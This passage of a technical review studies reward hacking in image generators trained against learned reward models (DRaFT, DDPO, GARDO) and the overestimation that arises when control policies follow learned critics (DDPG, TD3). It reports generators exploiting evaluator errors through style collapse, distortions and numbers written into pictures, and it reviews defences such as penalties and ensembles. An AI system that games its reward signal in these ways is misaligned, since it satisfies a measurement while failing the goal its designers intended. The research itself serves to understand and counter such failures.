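| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 | 0.077 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | 0.073 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.084 |

The gain more than doubles from DRaFT-50 to DRaFT-1, although the image size and evaluator are the same in every row. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows very large as it passes back through many denoising steps. For K above 30, its direction is also almost unrelated to that of the DRaFT-1 gradient. Clipping the gradient norm helped DRaFT-50 but did not close the gap. The path between the evaluator and the parameters can therefore change training speed by a factor of two or more at a fixed output dimension.

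### How fast the score rises

The comparison with DDPO used the LAION aesthetic predictor and 45 common animal names as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Clark and colleagues report that their method maximises this score more than 200 times faster. If that factor refers to reward queries, as in their plot, 250 queries were enough.

In the earlier worked example, following the gradient gained about 400 times as much as picking the best of 16 random changes for a picture of this size, but only slightly more than picking the best of 16 for the cheetah's six torques. The measured factor is similar to the 400 for pictures. The match is partly luck, since DDPO does more than pick the best of 16 and a trained reward model is not a random network. Still, the result fits the idea that a gradient helps more when the output has many numbers.

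Real improvements also arrive sooner with reward gradients, so a faster rise in the score does not necessarily mean faster exploitation. The original generator matched the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" less than half the time, but it almost always did after training with DRaFT-LV on a weighted mixture of three reward models.

Access to the gradient does not guarantee a fast rise in the evaluator's score either. Universal guidance uses the evaluator's gradient to steer each denoising step without changing the generator's parameters. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DDPO, compared the two methods on the aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf". The original generator averaged 5.95, universal guidance 6.14, and DDPO 6.63 after 20,000 queries. The comparison covered only this prompt and used settings recommended for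 a different task, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Clark and colleagues also applied deterministic policy gradient, the approach behind DDPG, to images. They treated each denoising step as an action, so each action had 16,384 numbers, the size of the latent, compared with 38 for the simulated dog. The critic was a copy of the reward model, adjusted to predict the final score from an intermediate step. This method worked better than DRaFT-50 but worse than the shorter versions of DRaFT, and the critic's predictions were poor for the early, noisy steps. The experiment did not test for exploitation, but it shows that a critic can guide actions of this size.

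### Collapse, colour and style

Training on the aesthetic predictor first improved the pictures and then made them nearly identical. The other evaluators led to different faults. Training on HPSv2 made the pictures more colourful and less photographic. The generator trained on the mixture of three reward models sometimes drew elaborate scenes for prompts that asked for a simple drawing. Training on the plain CLIP score raised that score, but picture quality fell after many training steps.

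HPSv2 scores give a rough idea of how much of the gain was real. DRaFT-LV raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 0.084. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a much larger generator, scores only 0.008 above Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the gain from training was about 11 times the difference between the two generators. It seems unlikely that people would see an improvement that large.

Clark and colleagues also changed either the training prompts or the training evaluator, and then measured HPSv2 on the same test prompts as before.

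| Training set-up for DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 score | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, matching prompts | 0.3467 | 0.077 | 100% |
| HPSv2, prompts from another collection | 0.3332 | 0.064 | 83% |
| PickScore as the evaluator | 0.2875 | 0.018 | 23% |

Most of the gain remained when the prompts changed, but only 23% remained when the evaluator changed. The generator had apparently learned a general style that suits one reward model. Clark and colleagues describe the transfer between reward models as fairly good, and PickScore may reward some real qualities that HPSv2 ignores. But some of the 23% may come from errors that the two models share.

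Jena and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and PickScore. The reward models gave the trained generators' pictures higher scores, but their CLIP scores, an estimate of how well pictures match their prompts, were consistently lower than those of the original generators. One cause was a drift towards a cartoon-like style, even when the prompt asked for a photo.

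### Tiny changes or visible ones

The fifth premise of the linear argument requires changes too small to affect quality, and such changes could in principle have produced the rise in the aesthetic score. Black and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the 50 untrained "wolf" pictures, so the scores of single pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the other animals are similar, a score of 7.4 is about seven standard deviations above the start. In the earlier worked example, a rise of that size took a change of 1% of a standard deviation in each pixel value, or about half a step on the 8-bit scale. If training could move the picture in only 16,384 random directions, one for each number in the latent, the change needed would be nearly three steps, which is still hard to see.

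Under these assumptions, a generator could have reached 7.4 with pictures that looked like its original ones, but the trained generator's pictures changed completely. Invisible changes could still have contributed a little to the score. Blurring the pictures slightly and scoring them again would help separate the visible and invisible contributions, but Clark and colleagues do not report such a test.

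Clark and colleagues also saw visible changes when they trained the generator with other evaluators. One was OWL-ViT, a network that finds objects in a picture from a written description and scores each one. When they trained the generator to raise OWL-ViT's score for "strawberry" with the prompt "a bowl of fruit", the bowls gradually filled with strawberries. When they trained it to lower the score for people at a farmers' market, the people disappeared and only vegetables remained. An attacker who changed pixels directly could probably have changed these scores with faint noise.

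Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to fool a classifier. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward rose with a ResNet-50's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like fur and markings. This exploits the classifier, since a person would still recognise the original animal, but the change is easy to see. They take the result as evidence that the classifier relies heavily on texture.

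One experiment did produce fine noise, by rewarding pictures that JPEG compression reproduces badly. With too much training, fine detail made the subject hard to recognise, and one octopus had more than eight arms. But the reward was a fixed formula, the squared difference between a picture and its compressed copy, and pictures full of fine texture are hard to compress. The score measured what the researchers had asked for, so the result is little evidence about errors in learned evaluators.

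The shared parameters, the fixed decoder and the use of the same denoising weights at every step all favour broad changes over fine noise. In DRaFT-1 the gradient passes only through the last step, which mostly affects detail. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights for the final steps and the original weights for the rest, the pictures changed substantially only if the trained weights covered at least the last 10 to 20 steps. So an update calculated through only the last step had also changed how the generator composes the picture.

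Another of their results is indirect evidence against the linearity premise. To save computation, they tried a version of DRaFT-LV that calculated the reward gradient once, for the finished picture, and reused it for the two slightly altered copies. Training became unstable, and the model did not learn effectively. They suspect that the gradient at the picture is not close enough to the gradient at a copy. If the reward model were nearly linear over that distance, the gradients would be about the same. The instability could have another source, but the result suggests that reward models curve within the range that training covers.

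### Failures without reward gradients

DDPO is a useful comparison because it uses the same pictures and scores but no derivatives. In one of the two failures Black and colleagues describe, the reward was the picture's JPEG file size at a fixed resolution, and the generator produced noise with no recognisable content. As with DRaFT, the generator correctly maximised the formula it was given, but nobody would want to maximise that formula.

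In the other case, the evaluator was LLaVA, a learned model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning appeared in the description. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, DDPO trained the generator to write the number into the picture. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Writing is a large, visible change, and DDPO produced it without any information about how the score depends on individual pixels. It only needed some pictures early in training to contain marks that LLaVA read as the right number.

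In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained a generator on four prompts against ImageReward, a reward model also built on human preferences, and used the aesthetic predictor to check when quality began to fall. The pictures were still good after 20,000 queries, but for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop before 25,000. Black and colleagues considered the decline neither severe nor unreasonably fast. DRaFT's small-scale run, trained against the aesthetic predictor, used only 8,000 pictures and had collapsed by the end. The evaluators and prompts differ, so this is only weak evidence that training on gradients makes the failure happen sooner.

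Newer work covers more kinds of reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates pictures, by reinforcement learning without reward gradients. They used four set-ups:

- the Human Preference Score (HPS)
- Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
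- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS alone raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were present. The colours became too strong, and the evaluation scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised prompt-matching scores but lowered appearance ratings, and the scenes became simple and centred on one object. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier but smaller gains.

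Distorted objects appeared in all four set-ups. Examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. These faults are visible but local, unlike a change of style across the whole picture.

Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more vulnerable because they have direct access to the reward gradient. Training with and without the reward gradient produces similar faults, such as oversaturated colours, which suggests that the gradient affects how soon exploitation begins more than what form it takes. No experiment described here trained the same generator both ways to the same score and asked people to compare the results.

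### What reward models overlook

If exploitation comes from gaps in the evaluator's judgement, we should be able to find them without training anything. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures and counted how often each reward model scored the clean picture higher, with a tie counting as half. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had judged that one contained distortions and the other did not.

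| Reward model | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and with 202 pairs the result would typically vary by about 0.035 by chance. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, which rates image quality, gave the distorted picture the higher score more often than not. Grounding DINO and ORM, which evaluate prompt matching, usually gave both pictures the same score, but when the scores differed, they were right about three times out of four.

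A training algorithm can exploit errors like these without making thousands of tiny changes. If the aesthetic predictor often rates a distorted picture above a clean one, any method that follows its scores will tend to tolerate distortions or even encourage them. Jena and colleagues add that most reward models built on large sets of human preferences agree with people in only 65% to 70% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in taste between raters, but much of it could be model error.

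Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, an evaluator for this specific fault. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward got 80% of the pairs right. Adding it to the HPS reward also changed the trained generators. The table shows ratings for realism and aesthetic quality from WISE, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4o rates the pictures.

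| Generator and reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untrained | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untrained | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS alone made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic and the larger generator's pictures less realistic, according to GPT-4o. The same reward model can therefore help a weak generator and damage a stronger one. ArtifactReward raised realism for both generators but lowered the aesthetic rating, probably because the colours were less exaggerated.

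### Collapse as the best solution

Jena and colleagues argue that the loss of variety comes from training the generator to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score of the pictures it produces, and has nothing to do with flaws in the reward model. Suppose a generator could produce only three pictures for a prompt, with scores of 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and produced each a third of the time. Its average score would be 7.1. Any shift of probability towards the third picture would raise the average, which reaches its maximum of 7.2 only when the generator produces that picture every time.

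Their proof extends this to all possible pictures. A generator's average score cannot exceed the highest score of any picture, and it equals that score only if the generator puts all of its probability on pictures that have it. The best generator therefore draws only the top-scoring picture or, if several tie for the highest score, any mix of them. The proof makes no assumption about the training method, and it would hold even if the reward model agreed perfectly with human taste.

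Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by applying dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, to the aesthetic predictor. The pictures collapsed even with 95% switched off. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward function with its own best picture, so the generator can still collapse towards it. Clark and colleagues also tried adding a reward for differences between the pictures in a batch. This increased variety, but the pictures scored lower and sometimes looked overly stylised.

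The details of the collapse are consistent with the proof. The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, so the same picture scores highest for every prompt. Clark and colleagues describe a generator that collapses to a single kind of picture. PickScore uses the prompt, so there should be one best picture per prompt. When Jena and colleagues trained SDXL on PickScore, six pictures for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn" had almost the same pose and background, whereas the original SDXL varied both.

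Collapse is weak evidence for an effect of output dimension, because dimension does not appear in the proof of collapse. A generator whose output was a single number would also collapse, always producing the number with the highest score. But a robot loses little if its policy always chooses the same good action in a given state, while people who ask for several pictures usually want them to differ. Image generation could therefore seem more vulnerable than control even if the mathematics were identical.

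The proof describes the best possible generator but doesn't establish how many training steps it takes to get there, so a larger output or a better gradient could still speed up the collapse. It also assumes that a generator can assign any probabilities to its outputs, which a real network can't do, although Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only low-rank weight updates.

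The proof also doesn't explain why pictures get worse. Clark and colleagues see reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing reward models, while Jena and colleagues call it an unavoidable result of the objective. They are partly describing different failures. Maximizing the reward is enough to lose variety, but quality falls only if the reward model also makes errors. If it judged pictures correctly, the single picture that survived would be excellent, with no distorted rackets or misspelled numbers.

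### Penalties for leaving the original generator

The usual defence is to subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original version. The most common penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the formula for the best generator under such a penalty. If p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator produces picture x, r(x) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is proportional to

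p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

If the original generator produces a sound picture and a distorted one equally often, and the reward model scores the distorted one 0.1 higher, the distorted picture becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the sound one with β = 0.1, and e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely with β = 0.02. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the total collapse that Jena and colleagues describe. A stronger penalty weakens the preference for the distorted picture but can't reverse it.

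Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) observed something similar in practice in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They trained diffusion models by reinforcement learning with a critic that predicts the final score from a noisy latent. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but pictures from runs with and without it showed the same kinds of faults at similar reward values. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes the timescale. The penalised generator therefore seems safer after the same number of training steps, but it is no better at the same score. They compared the faults by looking at the pictures, not by measuring them.

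The faults depended on the reward. With rewards built on human preferences, the pictures settled into recurring styles, colours and layouts. Rewards that check specific requirements, such as GenEval, which checks whether the picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement, usually had worse effects. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the requested objects were correct, but backgrounds went missing early in training. Jena and colleagues' proof does not predict this loss of variety, because many different pictures can pass such a check and tie for the highest score. The loss must have another cause, perhaps that a plain background makes objects easier to detect.

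Training on GenEval together with HPSv2 gave richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts, but they could still take over if training went on long enough. It also slowed progress on GenEval. Liang and colleagues' version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval when that was the only reward, and 0.924 when they trained on GenEval, HPSv2 and the CLIP score together. They still recommend stopping early.

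The strength of the penalty is also difficult to choose. Jena and colleagues added it to DRaFT-1 and tried strengths from 0.1 to 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced its best pictures at 0.1 and broke down at higher strengths, while SDXL produced its best at 10. Each strength required a new four-hour training run on eight processors.

LoRA scaling avoids this drawback. It multiplies the trained low-rank weight changes by a number below 1 after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original. In Clark and colleagues' cross-check with PickScore, this worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Jena and colleagues proved that LoRA scaling is equivalent to a penalty on changes to the weights, under a simplifying assumption about the shape of the reward near its maximum.

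Annealed Importance Guidance uses the original generator for the early denoising steps and shifts gradually to the trained one for the later steps. Early steps decide which picture will emerge, and later steps fill in detail. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found the results more varied than those of plain DRaFT and of higher quality. This also suggests that the damage from exploitation was not mainly fine noise from the last steps. If it had been, restoring the original generator in the early steps should have helped little, since the trained generator still controls the detail.

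GARDO applies the penalty only to pictures whose scores look untrustworthy. He et al. saw the need for a penalty when they trained a generator to write legible text, using a text-recognition program to supply the reward. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and artefacts. But they argue that penalising every picture slows learning and keeps the generator close to an original that was never ideal. GARDO calculates each picture's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other evaluators, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on text recognition, but only 30% on one of the other evaluators and 50% on the other, has an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

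He et al. report that penalising only the most uncertain pictures, about 10% of each batch, is enough to prevent reward hacking. GARDO also updates the reference generator periodically, so that the penalty doesn't keep the model close to the original, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the others.

This check can detect only errors that the other evaluators do not share. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, the aesthetic predictor scored the distorted picture higher in 118 of 202 pairs, and ImageReward did so in 62. When the training reward and both of these evaluators overrate the same distortion, GARDO assigns the picture a low uncertainty and does not penalise it.

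## What happens when control policies are trained through critics

When training exploits a critic, the evidence is a gap between the predicted and actual return, rather than the visibly garish or repetitive pictures that come from exploiting a reward model. Fujimoto and colleagues found this gap in a one-legged hopper controlled by three torques, although the linear argument suggests that such exploitation should be rare for outputs with so few dimensions.

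### Why following a critic selects its errors

DDPG trains its policy with the deterministic policy gradient. "Deterministic" means that the policy outputs a single action for each state, whereas other policies output a probability distribution and draw an action from it. If π(s) is the action in state s, φ the policy's parameters and J the expected return, then

∇J(φ) = average over states of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇π(s), taken at a = π(s)

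This is the chain-rule product described earlier, with ∇ₐQ as the critic's slope. A learned critic equals the true return plus an error, so its slope is the slope of the true return plus the slope of the error. The update uses only the sum, so it moves actions towards positive error as readily as towards high return.

Suppose a robot's only action is a torque, a, and the true return is 10 − 5(a − 0.2)², so the best torque is 0.2. The critic adds an error of 2(a − 0.2), which is zero at the best torque, positive above it and negative below it. Gradient ascent on the critic ends at 0.4, where the critic predicts 10.2 but the true return is 9.8. If the error had the opposite slope, training would end at 0, with the same predicted and true returns. In both cases the policy settles on the side where the critic overestimates the return.

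With several torques, each with its own error slope eᵢ and the same curvature, the overestimation is (e₁² + … + e_d²)/10. If every slope has a size of 2, this comes to 0.4 per torque, or 2.4 for six torques and 6.8 for 17. If instead the L2 norm of the vector of slopes stays at 2 as torques are added, the total stays at 0.4. Adding torques therefore increases the overestimation only if the error per torque does not shrink enough to offset it.

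### The maximum of noisy values

Selection of errors is easier to analyse when there are only a few actions to choose from, such as the moves in a video game. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for such tasks, estimates the return of each action and puts the largest estimate into its training target. Thrun and Schwartz worked out the effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Suppose all m actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The errors average zero, but the largest of the m errors averages

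ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The overestimate is ε/3 for two actions, 0.71ε for six and 0.89ε for 18. The training target multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ, so with m actions the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, because errors then seldom make a worse action's estimate the largest.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, derived a lower bound that does not require independent errors. They also assume that all actions are equally good. If the errors add up to zero and their mean square is C, the largest estimate is too high by at least

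√(C/(m − 1))

This bound falls as m grows, but the overestimation equals it only when m − 1 actions are slightly overrated and one is badly underrated. With more typical errors, the overestimation grows with the number of actions, which is consistent with Thrun and Schwartz.

The expected largest error among m actions grows at a rate that depends on how the errors are distributed. For independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it is at most σ√(2 ln m), which grows without limit as m increases. A robot's torques are continuous, but counting only the combinations in which each of the d torques is at its minimum or maximum gives m = 2^d. The bound is then about 1.2σ√d, the same √d scaling as in the linear argument, or 2.9σ for six torques and 4.9σ for 17. If the errors are instead uniform between −ε and ε, the expected largest error is already 0.97ε for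 six torques (64 combinations), and more torques add almost nothing.

These figures are upper limits for a policy trained by gradients. A critic's errors at similar actions are similar, so there are far fewer independent errors than combinations. The policy also climbs the critic's estimate from its current action and may stop at a nearby local maximum.

### Overestimation in DDPG

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that following a learned critic leads to overestimation, but their proof covers one small update and does not show how large the overestimation is. To see whether the effect matters in practice, they trained DDPG for a million time steps on the hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker with six torques. On both robots the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns.

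In another hopper experiment, they varied how quickly the copy of the critic that supplies DDPG's training targets followed the original. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged to similar values at every speed. When the policy was learning from the critic at the same time, a fast copy made the estimates diverge wildly. The critic's learning rule was the same in both conditions, so the divergence came from the interaction between the two networks. The policy shifts toward actions the critic overrates, and the critic then computes its next targets from their inflated scores.

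Errors can also add up over time. Each update leaves a residual error δ in the critic, and Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic therefore estimates the discounted sum of r − δ, where r is the reward at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a residual of −0.1 at every step, the estimate is too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, a tenth of the highest return a cheetah can earn. This calculation doesn't depend on the output dimension. A reward model for images doesn't have a similar weakness because it doesn't learn from its own predictions.

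Overestimation harms the policy only if the errors differ between actions. If the critic overrated every action in a state by 10, its slope with respect to the action would be correct and the policy would learn normally. Comparing average estimates with average returns can't distinguish the two cases.

### Taking the lower of two critics and averaging over nearby actions

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried to adapt Double DQN, a remedy from video games in which one network chooses the action and another evaluates it. They used the slowly changing copy of the critic as the second network. This barely helped because the policy also changes slowly, so the two networks gave nearly the same estimates. They then trained two policies with two critics, each critic learning from the other's estimates. This reduced the overestimation but did not remove it, since both critics learned from the same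 stored experience and from each other.

Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), trains one policy on one critic but uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target for both:

target = r + 0.99 × min(Q₁, Q₂)

If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the two critics score the next action at 60 and 55, the target uses the lower score and comes to 55.45. The higher score would have given 60.4. Taking the minimum tends to underestimate the true value. If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the minimum would average 0.56σ too low. This bias is accepted because training moves the policy away from underrated actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates do.

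The other remedy deals with narrow peaks in the critic's score. TD3 adds random noise to each torque in the next action before scoring it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5 in either direction. Over many samples, the target becomes an average over nearby actions. If a false peak is shaped like a bell curve with a width of 0.2 in every direction, averaging leaves 2^(−d/2) of its height, which is about 35% with three torques, 13% with six and 0.3% with 17. In theory, this remedy becomes more effective as d grows. But it does nothing about a false slope, because noise moves the action down the slope as often as up.

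TD3 also updates the policy once for every two critic updates, so the critics' errors can shrink between policy updates. The table shows average returns over ten trials when Fujimoto and colleagues removed one remedy at a time.

| Robot | Torques | Full TD3 | Without the lower of two critics | Without averaging over nearby actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,393 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,034 |
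| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9,533 | 9,793 | 8,988 |
| Ant | 8 | 4,185 | 850 | 4,155 |

Action dimension may affect how much a second critic helps, but something about the task matters at least as much. When TD3 stopped using the lower of its two critics' estimates, its return fell by 80% on Ant and by 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d, although Walker2d has twice as many torques as Hopper. Return did not fall on HalfCheetah, which has as many torques as Walker2d. A variant of TD3 that used the Double DQN idea achieved the highest HalfCheetah return of all, 10,307, although its critic overestimated about as much as DDPG's where this was measured. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, while a Hopper episode ends when the hopper falls, so an overrated action may reduce the return more on Hopper.

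Averaging over nearby actions helped most on the robot with the fewest torques and helped little on the Ant. Adding only this remedy to the tuned version of DDPG raised the Ant's return from 564 to 872, while adding only the rule of taking the lower of two critics' estimates raised it to 3,819. If narrow peaks were the main problem for actions with more dimensions, averaging should have helped most on the Ant, and more than taking the lower estimate did.

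### Small changes and extrapolation

Training can exploit a critic in two ways. It can shift every torque slightly in the direction that the critic's error favours, much like changing every pixel of an image by too little to see. It can also move the action a long way, to a part of the range where the critic had little or no training data and its score is an unreliable extrapolation.

In the earlier worked example, raising the score by one standard deviation required a shift of about 0.3 in each of the cheetah's six torques. With 17 torques, the shift is about 0.17 in each. TD3 explores by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each torque, so with six torques the required shift is three times that standard deviation. The policy has to leave the region that recent exploration covers before the score rises much, though actions stored from earlier versions of the policy may cover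 some of the area outside that region.

Long moves can also gain much more. In the same example, changes of 1% of a standard deviation gained a robot almost nothing. Moving each torque from the middle of its range to whichever end the critic favours gains 3.4 with six torques and 5.7 with 17. This calculation assumes a linear critic, which is least plausible over long distances, but it explains why extrapolation is the more likely failure in control.

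A policy that has pushed a torque to the end of its allowed range can be slow to bring it back. TD3's policy network ends in a tanh function, which keeps each torque within that range. The derivative of tanh at output a is 1 − a², so at a torque of 0.99 the gradient that reaches the parameters is about a fiftieth of what it would be at zero, though Adam compensates for part of this reduction.

Independently of √d, extrapolation should become more common as torques are added, because the stored actions cover less of the range of possible actions. Suppose an algorithm has stored a million actions, a common number, and we divide each torque's range into two halves. With six torques there are 64 combinations of halves, each with about 15,600 stored actions. With 17 torques there are 131,072 combinations, each with about 8. With the dog's 38 there are about 275 billion, almost all of them empty.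 In practice the stored actions cluster around what the policy has done, and a network can predict well for a new combination if each torque has a roughly separate effect on the return, but a critic for the dog still has to extrapolate over most of the range.

*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in humanoid robots. It says that when actions have more than 20 numbers, critics often have to score actions far from the training data, where they produce false spikes in value that attract the policy. It adds that taking the lower of two critics' estimates is often not enough to prevent this. The paper cites earlier work for these claims and uses them to motivate its method.

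### Evidence on action dimension

Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation on two robots, one controlled by three torques and the other by six. With only two action sizes, and returns on different scales, these measurements don't establish a trend. Newer work covers actions with more dimensions but mostly reports returns rather than overestimation.

Salla, Saravanan and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, come closest to measuring the quality of the critic's gradients. They train diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise in up to 20 steps. Their method improved returns less on the Ant than on HalfCheetah. In an appendix that was not necessarily peer-reviewed, they suggest that the Ant's critic has noisier gradients. They report a "Q-gradient reliability" of 0.58 for the Ant, which has eight torques, and 0.82 for HalfCheetah, which has six. They do not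 define this measure, and the robots also differ in their bodies, rewards and much else.

Under simple assumptions, the two extra torques also explain only a small part of the drop. Suppose the critic's slope has the same typical error for every torque, and the true gradient has the same norm for both robots. The squared length of the error then grows in proportion to d, the number of torques. If reliability meant the cosine between the learned and true gradients, 0.82 at six torques would imply about 0.78 at eight. The rest of the drop to 0.58 would have to come from other differences between the tasks.

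Other results from Salla and colleagues allow a rough check on the explanation. They estimated the critic's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply its score can change with the action. In separate tests, they removed the second critic they had used as a safeguard, and replaced the learned critic's values with true values in one of their training targets.

| Robot | Torques | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Change in return without two critics | Change in return with true values |
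|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 8.7 | −1.3% | +1.1% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 10.4 | −3.0% | +0.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9.8 | −5.9% | −2.5% |
| Ant | 8 | 11.2 | −3.3% | +0.7% |

True values did not help the Ant much more than the other robots, as they should have if a noisy critic were holding it back. Removing the second critic hurt HalfCheetah more than the Ant, the opposite of what Fujimoto and colleagues found. These results are weak evidence against the explanation, because each figure comes from only four runs and the policy may still have followed the learned critic elsewhere in training. The Lipschitz constants rise slightly with the number of torques, which fits the premise that the gradient norm does not shrink as the number of outputs grows, although the scores of the four robots are not on the same scale.

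*Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2024) shows the clearest pattern across sizes. Its method, Vlearn, has a critic that predicts the return from the state alone, so there is no slope with respect to the action for the policy to follow. Instead, the algorithm makes a stored action more likely if it led to a better result than the critic predicted for that state. The paper compares Vlearn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which follows a critic's gradient as DDPG does but trains a policy that acts partly at random.

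SAC achieved a higher return than Vlearn on HalfCheetah, which has six action dimensions. Vlearn was slightly ahead on the Ant, which has eight, and 25% ahead on the Humanoid, which has 17. On the dog, which has 38, SAC's learning was highly unstable, and it often finished below methods that learn only from fresh experience. Vlearn learned all three of the dog's movements. On ten tasks with a simulated hand that has 39 action dimensions, Vlearn had the best overall score but was not the best on every task.

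Otto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of learning a value for every combination of state and action. Other results from the same experiments complicate any explanation based on critic gradients:

- MPO, which scores actions with a critic but does not follow the critic's slope, also failed on the dog and did poorly on the Humanoid.
- A version of Vlearn with a different loss function, called V-trace, also used a critic that ignores actions, and it failed to learn the dog tasks.
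- Vlearn performed worse with one critic than with two, even though overestimation is not a direct problem for a critic of this kind. They suspect that the second critic acts as a general stabiliser.

The MPO result suggests that large actions make it hard to learn action values at all, whether or not the policy follows their gradient. Given the result with one critic, some of the benefit of a second critic in the TD3 table may be unrelated to overestimation.

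A cleaner experiment would add joints to the same robot. Kobayashi (2026) came close in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, giving the Ant a third joint on each leg, for 12 torques, and lengthening the Swimmer, a snake-like robot, to 15 segments and 14 torques. He trained each method 28 times. Max-min entropy (MME), a variant of SAC that uses an action-value critic, produced the best individual results on the Ant, but its learning was very unstable. Kobayashi thinks this is "probably" because MME easily generates wrong gradients for some actions, but he did not measure the gradients or the overestimation.

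The other comparisons weaken the evidence for a link to output dimension. A standard algorithm that learns from the gap between predicted and actual outcomes, rather than by following the slope of an action-value critic, failed on both enlarged robots. MME also failed completely on LunarLander and BipedalWalker, which have only two and four action dimensions, when the reward was a noisy measure of how closely the robot imitated an expert. Kobayashi again suspects wrong gradients. He does not compare the enlarged robots with the originals, so the results don't show how much the extra joints contributed. Adding joints also changes the body and makes the movement harder to learn.

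The humanoid results from Xue and colleagues are similarly hard to interpret. Their method reached about 1.8 times the final return of FastTD3, a version of TD3 for many simulators running in parallel, on a basketball task and about 3.5 times on a difficult balancing task. Its new critic predicts a range of possible returns and learns more cautiously where that range is wide, but the method also distributes exploration noise among the joints in a new way. Either change could have raised the returns, and returns don't measure overestimation.

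But Xue and colleagues also report that algorithms based on the deterministic policy gradient, especially FastTD3, have been the most reliable methods for whole-body humanoid control. These methods train the policy by following the critic's slope, so their reliability suggests that this can still work beyond 20 or so torques. Their success may depend on the large amount of new data that parallel simulators supply.

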